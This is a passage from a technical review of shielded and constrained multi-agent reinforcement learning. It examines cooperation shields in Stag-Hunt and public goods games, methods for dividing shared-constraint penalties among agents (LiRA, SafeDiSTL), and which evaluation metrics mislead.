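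The shield marks stopping as unsafe. Besides PPO, Chatterji and Acar tested Q-learning, in which an agent estimates the value of each action. They used two ways of exploring. An ε-greedy agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes picks one at random. A softmax agent is more likely to choose actions with higher estimates.

| Learning method | Training return, unshielded | Training return, shielded | Safety score, unshielded |
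|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 42.35 ± 36.62 | 100.50 ± 0.00 | 0.83 ± 0.23 |
| Q-learning, ε-greedy | 34.62 ± 46.59 | 100.50 ± 0.00 | 0.68 ± 0.23 |
| Q-learning, softmax | 1.73 ± 1.01 | 100.50 ± 0.00 | 0.73 ± 0.21 |

Unshielded agents rarely discover the reward for completing a game. If both choose at random, they get past a given step with probability 0.25 and reach the fifth step in only 0.4% of games, while stopping early gives a small but dependable reward.

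The standard deviations are so large that the averages probably describe few actual games. If every game ended either at the first turn or after the last, an average of 34.62 would mean that about a third of the games were complete, and the standard deviation would be about 47, almost exactly what Chatterji and Acar found for ε-greedy agents. Their figures show that the ε-greedy agents did better than the softmax agents, although they comment that the softmax agents did slightly better. In evaluation, where the agents explore less, the ε-greedy agents earned 34.70 and the softmax agents 30.10.

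The third symmetric experiment uses the two-player public goods game with a randomly varying factor f, which the players see before choosing. The shield keeps a running estimate of the average f. It marks keeping as unsafe if the estimate is at least 1, and investing as unsafe otherwise. It acts most strongly when the current f is close to the average. For example, when the average is 1.5, it forbids keeping in a round with f = 1.5 but gives keeping a 68% probability of being safe in a round with f = 0.5.

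Unshielded agents responded to the current f, while shielded agents behaved more consistently and their returns varied less. With an average f of 0.5, the shielded agents correctly learned to keep their coins but earned slightly less than unshielded agents because they missed the occasional round with a high f. Overall, Chatterji and Acar report that shielded agents matched or exceeded the unshielded ones in reward.

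These results are easier to judge against what some simple policies would earn. The table gives each player's expected return per round when both players have 2 coins each and follow the same policy.

| Policy of both players | Average f = 0.5 | Average f = 1.5 | Average f = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish: invest only when f is above 2 | 2.19 | 3.01 | 4.78 |
| Always invest if the average is at least 1, otherwise never | 2.00 | 3.00 | 5.00 |
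| Best for the group: invest whenever f is above 1 | 2.40 | 3.40 | 5.06 |

When f averages 1.5, switching from the selfish policy to always investing raises the cooperation rate from 31% to 100% but barely changes the return, because the players gain when f is between 1 and 2 and lose about as much when it is below 1. The actual shield is looser in unusual rounds, so its agents could do somewhat better than the second row. But a higher cooperation rate in this experiment wouldn't by itself be evidence of a better outcome.

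Chatterji and Acar say this shield targets the expected Nash equilibrium, which is the equilibrium of the game with f fixed at its average. That description is wrong when the average is 1.5, because keeping is then the better choice whatever the other player does. In that case, the shield targets what benefits the group on average.

### What a perfect score proves

Because the cooperation score in Stag-Hunt comes from the pure-cooperation shield's own rule (1 for Stag, 0 for Hare), agents under that shield are certain of their score before training begins. If the original policy plays Stag with probability p, the shielded policy plays it with probability

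```
p × 1 / (p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0) = 1
```

This holds for any p above zero. An agent whose original policy would hunt a stag once in a thousand rounds scores 1.00, the same as one that has fully learned to cooperate. The score confirms that the shield works as designed but doesn't show whether the agent learned anything.

Return provides some independent evidence, because it comes from the game rather than the shield. A shield that forbade Stag would also score perfectly by its own rule, but the return of 2 per round would show that its norm was a poor one. When a shield leaves only one action, however, the shield and the rules of the game together determine the return. Two agents that can only continue in Centipede must get 100.50 each, which is why three learning methods produced the same figure with no variation, and two fixed programs that always continued would have earned the same amount.

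Chatterji and Acar mainly claim that shields can steer agents towards a chosen equilibrium, and the Stag-Hunt results support this. Agents that would otherwise have settled on Hare ended up at the better equilibrium. A trial with the shield off could show whether they would stay there without it. Stag is the best reply to Stag, so two agents that had learned to hunt together in their original policies would have no reason to stop. But in a public goods game with five players and an f of 2.5, selfish agents would have a reason to go back to keeping their coins.

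The score for the mixed-equilibrium shield is more informative because it is based on the other shield's rule. Agents with the mixed-equilibrium shield should play Stag 60% of the time, and they played it 58% of the time. Their cooperation score of 0.58 is therefore close to full compliance with their own norm, but ranking the shields by cooperation would make it look like a partial failure.

Return also provides a check here, because two agents can each play Stag 60% of the time whether their choices are independent or correlated. With the payoffs introduced earlier, where a joint hunt yields 5, they would earn 2.6 per round if they chose independently, as the equilibrium requires, and 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.8 if they always chose the same action. The observed return of 2.57 fits independent choices.

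It is unclear, though, how this shield produced the result. Its definition compares an agent's last 50 actions with the target and makes each action unsafe in proportion to the difference. Suppose an agent has played Stag 80% of the time. Its share of Stag is 0.2 too high and its share of Hare is 0.2 too low. The shield ignores the signs, so both actions are safe with probability 0.8, and the reweighting leaves the policy exactly as it was:

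```
π⁺(Stag) = 0.8 × 0.8 / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.8
```

With two actions, the differences are always equal in size, so the variance in the earlier formula is zero. For the same reason, the training penalty doesn't favour either action. The shield as defined therefore can't account for a rise in cooperation from 1% to 58%. The software presumably differs from the definition, perhaps in how it scales the two differences, so anyone repeating the experiment would need to check the code.

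### Results when only some agents have a shield

For the asymmetric setting, Chatterji and Acar used groups of five and varied the number of shielded agents from 0 to 5. They also compared three degrees of parameter sharing among PPO agents, which have an actor network that chooses actions and a critic network that estimates future reward. The agents either had separate actors and critics, shared only the critic, or shared both.

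The first game is the public goods game with a shield that always makes the agent invest. Chatterji and Acar ran it with average values of 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2.5, 5 and 7.5 for the multiplication factor f. With five players, a selfish agent that sees f should invest only when f is above 5. This is the case in fewer than 1% of rounds when the average is 2.5, in half of rounds when it is 5, and in more than 99% when it is 7.5.

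For averages between 1 and 5, the group cooperated more and earned more as the number of shielded agents grew. For any given number of shielded agents, agents that shared both networks cooperated at least as much as the others. At an average of 7.5, all versions cooperated at high rates, as selfish agents would also do.

At a factor of 0.5, where investing a coin destroys half of it, the group earned less with every additional shielded agent. The investor and the other four agents each receive a tenth of the coin, so the investor loses 0.9. Agents that shared both networks cooperated the most here too. Chatterji and Acar conclude that learning together with shielded agents can make unshielded agents more cooperative even when it reduces their own rewards. They call this behaviour prosocial, but at this factor it harms the group as well as the investor.

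The second game, Markov Stag-Hunt, takes place on a grid. In the two-agent version, the grid has 5 × 5 cells, one stag and two plants, and an episode lasts 200 steps. At each step, an agent moves to a neighbouring cell or stays put. An agent that reaches a plant harvests it for a reward of 2. If two agents are on the stag's cell, they catch it and get 10 each, but an agent there alone loses 2. Plants and stags reappear elsewhere after each harvest or attempted hunt. Chatterji and Acar based the game on a short description of an earlier one whose code isn't public, and they warn against comparing results between the two games.

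Here they used the stronger of their two shields. It directs an agent to approach the stag, wait beside it until another agent is near, and then hunt.

In all three versions, the group caught more stags as the number of shielded agents grew. The effect was strongest among agents that shared both networks, which clearly outperformed the others when only two agents were shielded. They also earned the most reward, although they incurred the most penalties for hunting alone.

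Plant harvests were harder to interpret. As more agents had shields, harvests rose among agents that shared both networks but fell slightly in the other two versions. Chatterji and Acar suggest that sharing may have made the agents more alike and better at taking easy rewards, or that agents near the stag hunted while others harvested. Group totals can't separate these explanations, but counting each agent's stags and plants at different distances from the stag would help.

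### Removing the forced cooperators from the average

A shield that forces some agents to cooperate raises the group's cooperation rate even if it has no effect on the others. Suppose that k of n agents have shields, and let C be the group's cooperation rate. It is a weighted average of the rates of the two groups, so one can solve for the rate of the unshielded agents:

```
C            = (k/n) × C_shielded + (1 − k/n) × C_unshielded

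C_unshielded = (C − (k/n) × C_shielded) / (1 − k/n)
```

A group's cooperation rate can hide how rarely its unshielded agents cooperate. In a hypothetical group of five, if three agents always cooperate and the group's rate is 0.68, the other two, which are unshielded, cooperate in only (0.68 − 0.6) / 0.4 = 0.2 of their decisions.

The same applies to trends. If unshielded agents always cooperate at a rate of 0.2, whatever happens around them, the group's rate still rises steadily with each shield:

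| Shielded agents | Group's cooperation rate | Unshielded agents' rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 1.00 | – |

The rise in cooperation that Chatterji and Acar found in the public goods game is therefore not evidence that shields influence unshielded agents. The rise in reward is not evidence of this either, because each investor adds f − 1 coins to the group's total whether or not anyone else responds.

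Their comparison between degrees of parameter sharing is much better evidence. Every version has the same number of shielded agents, so the forced part of the cooperation rate is the same and any difference must come from the unshielded agents. For example, if three of five agents had shields and the group's rate was 0.68 without sharing and 0.76 with it, the unshielded agents' rate would have doubled from 0.2 to 0.4.

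The correction also magnifies errors. With three of five agents shielded, an error of 0.04 in the group's rate becomes 0.1 in the unshielded agents' rate, and with four shielded it becomes 0.2. The correction also requires the shielded agents' actual rate, which may be below 1 if the shield is probabilistic. Recording each agent's decisions separately is more accurate and easy to do in a simulator.

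In Markov Stag-Hunt, this subtraction isn't possible because a hunt involves at least two agents. If only shielded agents hunted, one agent alone would catch nothing, two would form one possible pair, three would form three, and five would form ten. The number of stags caught could therefore rise steeply without any change in the unshielded agents. A tester can instead keep separate counts of hunts by shielded agents only, by mixed groups and by unshielded agents only. Hunts by unshielded agents only are the clearest sign that cooperation has spread, since an unshielded agent in a mixed group may simply have stepped onto the stag's cell while a shielded agent was there.

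### Why agents that share parameters are not unconstrained

When all agents share an actor, shielding some of them can also change how the unshielded agents behave, because every agent's experience updates the same network. Suppose training adjusts a single number, the network's tendency to invest. The experience of each of three shielded agents raises it by 0.2, and the experience of each of two unshielded agents lowers it by 0.1. The net change is 3 × 0.2 − 2 × 0.1 = +0.4, so all five agents invest more, even though the unshielded agents' own experience would have made them invest less.

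No shield adjusts these agents' choices, so they act unconstrained, but the constraint did affect their training. Their results therefore don't show how separately trained agents would respond to constrained ones. A company that constrains its own robots can't expect a competitor's robots, trained on a different network, to become more cooperative in the same way. Agents that share only a critic affect each other's training less, because they learn from common estimates of future reward but keep separate rules for choosing actions.

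Sharing parameters doesn't promote cooperation by itself. When no agents in Markov Stag-Hunt had shields, those that shared both networks did worst, with minimal rewards and almost no compliance with the shield's rule. This strengthens the case that parameter sharing spread the shields' influence in the mixed groups.

Unshielded agents may also cooperate more because shielded partners make cooperation more rewarding. In Markov Stag-Hunt, if a partner joins with probability q, stepping onto the stag's cell yields 10q − 2(1 − q) on average. If the stag and a plant are equally close, hunting beats the plant's reward of 2 when q is above 1/3. A shielded agent that waits beside the stag can easily raise q above that level, so a selfish agent may learn to hunt without sharing any parameters. In the public goods game, the return on an agent's own coin doesn't depend on what the others do, so shielded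 partners give unshielded agents no selfish reason to invest more often in rounds where f is below 5. The public goods game is therefore the better test of influence through shared parameters.

### What to report for each group

A tester should report violations, cooperation and return for each group, then compare the two groups' returns. The table continues the example of three agents that always invest and two that invest a fifth of the time, with f fixed at 2.5 and one coin per agent per round. The last row compares their returns with a run in which no agent is constrained and all five invest a fifth of the time.

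| | Three constrained agents | Two unconstrained agents | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of the agent's own constraint | 0% | Not applicable | – |
| Decisions that go against the constrained agents' rule | 0% | 80% | 32% |
| Cooperation rate | 100% | 20% | 68% |
| Mean return per round | 1.70 | 2.50 | 2.02 |
| Change from the run without constraints | +0.40 | +1.20 | +0.72 |

The first two rows need to be separate. An unconstrained agent that keeps its coin breaks no rule that applies to it, so counting this as a violation would penalise the training method for behaviour it was not designed to prevent. Leaving such decisions out would hide how much of the group's behaviour the rule does not cover. The tester can score unshielded agents by the shield's rule without enforcing it, as Chatterji and Acar did in some of their experiments.

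The constrained agents' loss to the others is the difference between the two mean returns, 0.80 coins per round here. This figure should be read with the last row, because it doesn't show whether the constrained agents would be better off if nobody had a constraint. At f = 0.5, with the same behaviour, the constrained agents would get 0.34 and the others 1.14, so the difference would again be 0.80. The others take advantage of the constrained agents in both cases, but compared with the run without constraints, the constrained agents would earn 0.56 less at f = 0.5, whereas they earn 0.40 more at f = 2.5.

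Breaking results down by agent is also useful in symmetric settings. A hard shield like that of ElSayed-Aly and colleagues may keep correcting the same agent, as in the corridor example, even though its rule applies to every agent. Counting each agent's corrections would reveal this, even when there are no collisions.

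## Who is responsible when agents break a shared constraint?

If each agent has a constraint on its own cost, a tester can tell from the cost record which agent broke its constraint. The cost of a shared constraint depends on several agents' actions, so the record shows only that the team broke it. In the transport task of Zheng and colleagues, three robots push one package past an obstacle, and the team violates the constraint if the package comes too close. This can happen without any robot touching the obstacle. Because the package's path depends on all three pushes, a tester can measure how far the package went over the limit but cannot tell which robot should have pushed differently.

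Penalizing all three robots equally doesn't show which of them should adjust, either. In Zheng and colleagues' illustration, every robot reacts to the penalty, their corrections conflict, and the package gets stuck. It would have cleared the obstacle if one robot had pushed it sideways while the other two kept pushing towards the goal.

A task can have both shared and individual constraints. Zheng and colleagues' method lets each robot have its own limits on how close it may come to obstacles and to the edge of the workspace, with separate budgets and penalty weights. Hitting a wall then counts fully against the robot that hit it, even if that robot had little influence on the package. Testers should also keep separate records for the two kinds of constraint, because good handling of the package could otherwise make up for a robot that keeps hitting walls.

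### Equilibrium when agents must stay within a limit

In an ordinary Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by any change to its own policy, but constraints forbid some changes. Alatur, He and colleagues (2023) therefore use a constrained Nash equilibrium in *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games*. The joint policy must satisfy the constraints, and no agent may be able to gain by changing its own policy in a way that keeps them satisfied.

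Whether a policy change counts as an available option for a player depends on whose constraints it has to satisfy. In *Constrained Cost-Coupled Stochastic Games with Independent State Processes*, Altman, Avrachenkov and colleagues give each player its own constraints, and a player that changes its policy has to satisfy only those. Suppose two radio transmitters each have a limit on the interference they receive. If one transmits more strongly, it may push the other over its limit, but the change still counts as an available option. If the two instead share one limit on total interference, a change that breaks it doesn't count.

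To measure how far agents are from equilibrium, a tester can use exploitability, which adds up what each agent could gain by changing its policy alone. *Generative Adversarial Equilibrium Solvers* (2023) gives a version for games with shared constraints. With Rᵢ for agent i's expected return and π₋ᵢ for the policies of all the others, it is

```
exploitability(π) = Σᵢ max [ Rᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Rᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ]
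                    over policies πᵢ′ for which (πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) is feasible
```

A tester can freeze all but one agent's policy, train that agent further under the same constraint, and measure how much its return rises. This gives a lower bound on what the agent could gain by changing its policy, since training may not find the best change.

### One limit, many equilibria

Suppose two machines share a power line. They draw x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and the line can carry a total of 1. The first machine earns 2·x₁ and the second earns x₂. Both earn more by drawing more power, so they use the whole limit. Neither can then draw more without breaking the constraint, so every split with x₁ + x₂ = 1 is a constrained Nash equilibrium.

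Without the limit, each machine would draw 1, and they would earn 2 and 1 respectively. The last two columns show how much of this each gives up.

| x₁ | x₂ | Violations | Returns | Social welfare | First gives up | Second gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2, 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.5, 0.25 | 1.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1, 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.33 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67, 0.67 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
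| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Welfare ranges from 1 to 2, and either machine can end up bearing all of the restraint. The violation count and exploitability are both zero in every row, so neither measure distinguishes these outcomes. If each machine instead had its own limit of 0.5, the only equilibrium would be the middle row. Individual limits determine how much each machine must hold back, but here they also rule out the splits with the highest welfare.

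At the equal split, the first machine would gain 1 by drawing full power and the second would gain 0.5, but the constraint rules out both changes. A tester who ignored the constraint would report an exploitability of 1.5 for agents that are in equilibrium.

If both machines draw 0.4, 0.2 of the capacity is unused. Either machine can take it, so exploitability is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. But if both take it at once, they draw 1.2 and overload the line. Li and Azizan (2024), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium*, describe this as a central difficulty in training, because each agent's update changes what the others can safely do. In their method, agents update one at a time.

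Exploitability is also meaningless when the joint policy is infeasible. If both machines draw 0.8, each would have to cut back to 0.2 to restore feasibility on its own, at a loss of 1.2 for the first and 0.6 for the second. The formula gives −1.8, which looks better than the 0 of an equilibrium. With a third machine on the line, the formula would be undefined, because the third has no feasible choice when the others draw 1.6 in total. Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints*, note that violations by some players can leave others without any feasible response. Testers should therefore check feasibility first and calculate exploitability only for feasible joint policies.

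### Equal penalties, unequal burdens

Most constrained methods apply the same penalty weight for a shared cost to every agent, which can leave one agent bearing the whole burden of meeting the constraint. Suppose each machine is penalized 1.5 per unit of power. The first machine earns 2 per unit, so it still gains 0.5 and takes all the power. The second earns 1 per unit, so it would lose 0.5 and uses none.

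This outcome has the highest welfare because the power goes to the machine that earns more from it. Equal penalties don't always produce a sensible result. *Generalized Nash Equilibrium Solutions in Dynamic Games With Shared Constraints* (Pustilnik and Borrelli, 2025) describes a three-car example where the third car would be expected to block the second, but it doesn't in the equal-penalty solution.

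A designer can also make the penalties unequal on purpose. *Nash and Wardrop equilibria in aggregative games with coupling constraints* (2017) restates Rosen's 1965 result that the relative weights on the agents' penalties correspond to how the burden of meeting the constraint is split. *Non Normalized Shared-Constraint Dynamic Games for Human-Robot Collaboration with Asymmetric Responsibility* (2025) applies this to a person and a robot working together. A coefficient between 0 and 1 divides the penalty between them, with 0.5 making their penalties equal. Changing the coefficient alters their movements and how much effort each makes.

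With several learners, a common penalty weight may not lead to a feasible policy. In an example from Alatur and colleagues, two agents receive the same reward and each choose 1 or 2. They get 3 if both choose 1, 4 if both choose 2, and 2 if they differ. Only two 2s have a cost, of 1, and the budget is 0.5. At a penalty weight of 1, both matching combinations are worth 3 after the penalty, so a method that has found this weight can settle on either. If the agents settle on two 2s, their expected cost is twice the budget. If they settle on two 1s, they are in a constrained equilibrium but earn 3, less than the 3.09 they would get under the best feasible policy, in which each independently chooses 2 about 71% of the time.

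The problem arises because the agents choose independently. With a shared coin toss, they could both play 1 half the time and both play 2 the other half, for an average reward of 3.5 and a cost of exactly 0.5. A single learner controlling both choices could do the same, and Alatur and colleagues note that penalty methods have a sound theoretical basis in the single-agent case. With several agents, the constraint may be violated even when the penalty weight has stopped changing, so the tester has to measure the cost of the final joint policy.

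### Learning how to divide the penalty

Cao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bears the Burden?*, let the training process choose the division. They start from two delivery robots at a narrow corridor, one with an urgent package and one on its way to collect a package. Either can give way to avoid a collision, but delaying the loaded robot costs more. Their method, LiRA, keeps one penalty weight λ for the shared cost c and gives each of n agents a responsibility share ρᵢ. The agent learns from

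```
rᵢ − n × λ × ρᵢ × c        with every ρᵢ ≥ 0 and Σᵢ ρᵢ = 1
```

With three agents and λ = 0.5, equal shares give each agent a penalty of 0.5 per unit of cost. Shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 change the penalties to 0.75, 0.45 and 0.3, with the same average. The team's total cost still determines λ, and the rewards and costs used for evaluation stay the same.

To choose the shares, LiRA copies the current agents and trains each copy for a few updates. It measures the copies' social welfare, estimates how welfare would respond to different shares, and adjusts the shares accordingly. It then discards the copies and continues training the real agents. In the building task described below, each cycle uses 24 short simulated runs for these trials and only 10 to train the real agents, so counting only the training runs would greatly understate how much experience the method needs.

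Cao and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, each choice of shares selects one equilibrium, and that the equilibrium moves smoothly as the shares change. Every active constraint, meaning one that the agents use to its limit, stays exactly at its budget along the way, while welfare can vary. One of their examples, with numbers filled in, shows how. Two agents would each like to choose an action of 1, and each loses half the squared distance from it. A shared constraint limits the sum of their actions to 1. In equilibrium, agent i chooses 1 − ρᵢ, so the sum is always 1 and

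```
W = −½ × (α₁ρ₁² + α₂ρ₂²)
```

where αᵢ is the weight of agent i's losses in social welfare. If both weights are 1, equal shares are best, with a welfare of −0.25, and shares of 0.75 and 0.25 give −0.31. If the first agent's losses count three times as much, equal shares give −0.5, and the best shares, 0.25 and 0.75, give −0.375. Learned shares can therefore improve on equal ones only if restraint costs the group more from some agents than from others.

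The power line doesn't meet the conditions of the proof, because the machines' returns rise linearly. The first machine takes all the power if its share of the penalty is below two-thirds, and the second takes it all if that share is higher. At exactly two-thirds, the penalties cancel both machines' earnings and any split is possible. Neural-network policies don't meet the conditions either, as Cao and colleagues acknowledge, so the evidence for LiRA in realistic tasks has to come from experiments.

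They tested it on four tasks. In the first, three buildings control their cooling under a cap on the district's electricity use. In the others, 400 agents manage an inventory, seven agents harvest apples in the Melting Pot version of the commons game, and four agents drive cars. The table gives means and standard deviations over three seeds, or six for driving.

| Task | Welfare, equal shares | Welfare, LiRA | Cost, equal shares | Cost, LiRA | Budget |
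|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings (thousands; kWh) | −16.87 ± 3.04 | −14.51 ± 1.66 | 28.44 ± 5.97 | 28.73 ± 7.48 | 28.76 |
| Inventory (millions) | −596.31 ± 5.00 | −591.36 ± 4.48 | 21.51 ± 0.25 | 21.30 ± 0.18 | 20.35 |
| Harvesting | 42.73 ± 12.22 | 50.27 ± 2.53 | 33.24 ± 10.08 | 36.82 ± 2.40 | 68 |
| Driving (events per 1,000 steps) | 49.72 ± 22.20 | 64.26 ± 19.98 | 1.017 ± 0.343 | 0.890 ± 0.407 | 1.00 |

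The inventory task also has a second constraint, which all methods met. LiRA had the highest mean welfare in every task, and its largest gain over equal shares was 29%, in driving. A third method, which learns a separate penalty weight for each agent, came closer to LiRA in driving than equal shares did, with a welfare of 60.94, but it had 1.337 safety events per 1,000 steps. In the building task, this method gave exactly the same results as equal shares because its weights start equal and all respond to the same district cost, so they never diverge.

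These results give limited support to the idea that dividing the penalty better among agents leads to a better equilibrium at the same cost. In the harvesting task, the cost is only about half the budget, so under the usual update rule the penalty weight falls towards zero and soon leaves little penalty to divide. Cao and colleagues attribute the gain to using more of the budget. In the inventory task, every method exceeded the budget for the constraint shown.

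The building task is closest to the theory, because the mean cost almost equals the budget. But with three seeds, a mean of 28.73 and a standard deviation of 7.48, at least one of the trained policies must have had a cost of 33 kWh or more. The agents met the budget only on average across seeds, as they did with equal shares. Cao and colleagues also tried six nearby settings of LiRA on the same three seeds. All six had a mean cost above the budget, and three had lower welfare than equal shares. The setting in the table was the best of the seven, so its advantage may be partly luck.

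Results for the individual buildings, from one episode with one seed, suggest another explanation for the gain.

| Building | Responsibility share | Change in electricity use (kWh) | Change in comfort reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.395 | −37.6 | +4,430 |
| 2 | 0.387 | −32.7 | +480 |
| 3 | 0.218 | −18.9 | −30 |

With equal shares of the penalty, Building 1 was too cold for 314 of the 719 steps. Cooling it less saved electricity and made it more comfortable. The agent with the largest share of the penalty therefore also gained the most, so responsibility shares do not measure how much each agent sacrifices.

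The agents with equal shares were probably not in equilibrium, because Building 1 could apparently have raised its own reward while reducing the shared cost. Training lasted only 300 updates of 12 steps each, or about five episodes of experience. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from a stronger correction to a poorly trained policy rather than from a better choice among equilibria.

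### Tracing a violation to each agent's actions

LiRA assigns responsibility according to who should adjust for the good of the group. SafeDiSTL, Zheng and colleagues' method, assigns it according to how much each agent's action influenced the violation. The results can differ when, for example, both robots in the corridor have the same influence on a collision but the group does better if the one without the urgent package gives way.

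SafeDiSTL records a complete episode and calculates the cost increment Δc(t) at each step, which is the rise in the worst violation so far. It then uses the simulator's equations of motion to calculate how much the violation would change if an agent's action at that step changed slightly and the other recorded actions stayed the same. The size of this effect is the agent's sensitivity z(i,t). Because the calculation runs to the end of the episode, it includes effects that appear only after a delay. The method then divides the cost increment in proportion to the sensitivities:

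```
weight of agent i          w(i,t) = z(i,t) / Σⱼ z(j,t)
cost assigned to agent i   c̃(i,t) = n × Δc(t) × w(i,t)
```

Suppose that the cost increment is 2 and the three robots have sensitivities of 6, 3 and 1.

| Robot | Sensitivity | Weight | Assigned cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0.6 | 3 × 2 × 0.6 = 3.6 |
| B | 3 | 0.3 | 3 × 2 × 0.3 = 1.8 |
| C | 1 | 0.1 | 3 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.6 |

The mean of the three assigned costs is 2, the original increment. If no robot has any measurable influence, the method divides the cost equally. Each robot learns from the team's reward minus the penalty weight times its own assigned cost. The penalty weight depends on the team's undivided cost, so the division doesn't make the constraint stricter or looser overall.

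The worst violation depends on a single moment, so actions that affect only other moments would have a sensitivity of zero. Zheng and colleagues therefore calculate sensitivities from a smoothed version of the violation, in which near-worst moments also count. They still use the exact violation for the cost and for deciding whether an episode was safe.

The experiments also included agents trained with equal shares, to test whether the division matters. In the transport task with one obstacle, the sensitivity-based division achieved a safe-success rate of 35.6%, compared with at most 5.6% for equal shares. In the traffic task, however, one version with equal shares did slightly better than SafeDiSTL. Its agents completed 78.6% as many trips as agents trained without the constraint, compared with 71.4% for SafeDiSTL, and both almost eliminated the time above the limit. This may be because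 the traffic agents have similar roles, since each controls the flow from one outer region into the same centre, while the robots around a package often need to do different things.

The method needs a differentiable simulator, which is hard to obtain when objects collide or slide against each other. Zheng and colleagues suggest changing each action slightly and rerunning the simulation instead. But a 500-step episode with three robots and two action values per robot has 3,000 values to change, though only the steps where the cost rises need checking.

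Sensitivity also measures the size of an agent's influence but not its direction. Robot A in the table might have been pushing the package away from the obstacle, making the collision less severe, and it would still get the largest share of the cost. Sensitivity depends on the units of the actions too. If an engineer rescales robot C's controls so that the same command produces six times the force, the robot's sensitivity rises from 1 to 6, even if it issues smaller commands and moves exactly as before.

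An agent may also be able to reduce its assigned cost without making the team safer. If robot A's sensitivity fell from 6 to 2 while the violation stayed the same, its cost would fall from 3.6 to 2, and the costs of B and C would rise to 3 and 1. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge a related point, that keeping the total cost unchanged doesn't ensure that the agents' updates reduce the shared cost as directly as possible.

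To check whether an agent helped or harmed, a tester can replay the episode with a different action for that agent. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) bases responsibility on this kind of comparison and also considers what each agent was capable of doing. If the package overlaps the obstacle by 6 cm in the original episode and by 9 cm when robot A doesn't push, robot A was helping. The result depends on which replacement action the tester chooses. Replacing one agent at a time can also miss shared causes. If two robots each push hard enough to cause a collision alone, the package still hits the obstacle when either one stops, so a tester who records only whether a collision happened would find neither robot responsible.

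### What to report for a shared constraint

A paper should report each agent's mean cost as well as the team's. The environment provides each agent's cost directly when constraints are individual, but under a shared constraint these figures depend on how the tester divides the cost, so the paper has to state the rule. In the three-robot example, the costs are 2 each under equal division and 3.6, 1.8 and 0.6 under SafeDiSTL's rule. The undivided cost should appear next to them, because only it shows whether the team met its budget.

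The highest mean cost of any agent is also worth reporting, since it shows whether the cost is concentrated on one agent. For the robots it is 3.6, against a team mean of 2. Testers should average each agent's cost over all episodes before taking the highest, because if a different robot has a cost of 3.6 in each episode, the cost may be evenly spread over time.

Neither figure shows who gave up return to keep the team safe. In the power-line example, all costs above the limit are zero, but one machine may earn nothing. A simple measure is

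```
return given up by agent i = its return when trained without the constraint
                             − its return when trained with it
```

At the equal split, the first machine gives up 1 and the second 0.5, so the first bears two-thirds of the loss, but each gives up half of what it would have earned. Reporting both measures is useful because agents' rewards may be in units that aren't comparable. The Gini coefficient of the returns doesn't measure how the loss is shared, since agents can have unequal returns for reasons unrelated to the constraint.

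The measure can be negative. In the narrow-bridge game, if the constraint leads the same car to give way every time, that car's return falls from 2 to 1 and the other's rises from 2 to 5. The first car gives up 1 and the second gives up −3. The second car's gain of 3 is the whole welfare gain of 2 plus the 1 that the first car loses.

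## Why is a violation count not enough to compare methods?

In Markov Stag-Hunt, a grid world where agents can hunt stags together or harvest plants alone, an agent that steps onto the stag's cell without a partner loses 2 points. Chatterji and Acar counted these solo-hunt penalties for pairs of agents with no shield, a weak shield and a strong shield. The first four rows below give their means per episode during training, and the last two are calculated from them.

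| | No shield | Weak shield | Strong shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo-hunt penalties | 5.50 | 14.25 | 11.07 |
| Stags hunted | 0.09 | 12.80 | 77.32 |
| Plants harvested | 18.74 | 18.73 | 11.33 |
| Return per agent | 13.71 | 68.48 | 386.86 |
| Attempts to hunt | 5.59 | 27.05 | 88.39 |
| Share of attempts that failed | 98% | 53% | 13% |

The unshielded agents had the fewest penalties because they rarely tried to hunt. The number of penalties is the number of attempts times the share that fail. Agents with the strong shield made about 16 times as many attempts as unshielded agents and failed about an eighth as often per attempt, so they had twice as many penalties but 28 times the return. A ranking by penalties would still put the unshielded agents first and the weakly shielded agents last.

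These shares make sense only if the stag and penalty counts use the same unit, and the rewards show that they do. A plant is worth 2, a stag 10 and a penalty −2, so for the strong shield the average return of the two agents should be

```
(2 × 11.33 + 10 × 77.32 − 2 × 11.07) / 2 = 386.86
```

This matches the return in the table exactly, and the other two columns agree to within 0.02. Each partner in a joint hunt gets 10, so a stag that two agents catch must appear twice in the count. Penalties also appear once for each agent that incurs them. Counting each joint hunt only once would raise the failure shares to 99%, 69% and 22% without changing their order.

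The penalty is a loss within the game, separate from the constraints the shields enforce. The weak shield requires agents to hunt when both are beside the stag and doesn't restrict them otherwise. Under this shield, an agent loses 2 points but breaks no rule if it steps onto the stag's cell while its partner is far away. An agent that walks away from the stag to harvest a plant breaks the strong shield's rule without incurring a penalty. The example still shows a problem with counting violations, because any count of unwanted events falls when agents avoid the situations in which those events can happen.

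A method with a low failure rate per attempt can still cause more harm in total. If every failed hunt injured a bystander, the strong shield would double the injuries despite its low failure rate. The count measures total harm, while the failure rate measures how well agents handle the risks they take. A tester needs both, along with a measure of what the agents achieved.

### Agents that do little

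In the speed-limit tasks described earlier, a robot that hasn't learned to run can hardly ever break the limit. Shmueli and Shperberg trained MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian on three such tasks with a budget of 25. After 1 million steps of experience, both methods had costs close to zero. Shmueli and Shperberg attribute this to an undeveloped gait, an explanation that can be checked against their longer runs.

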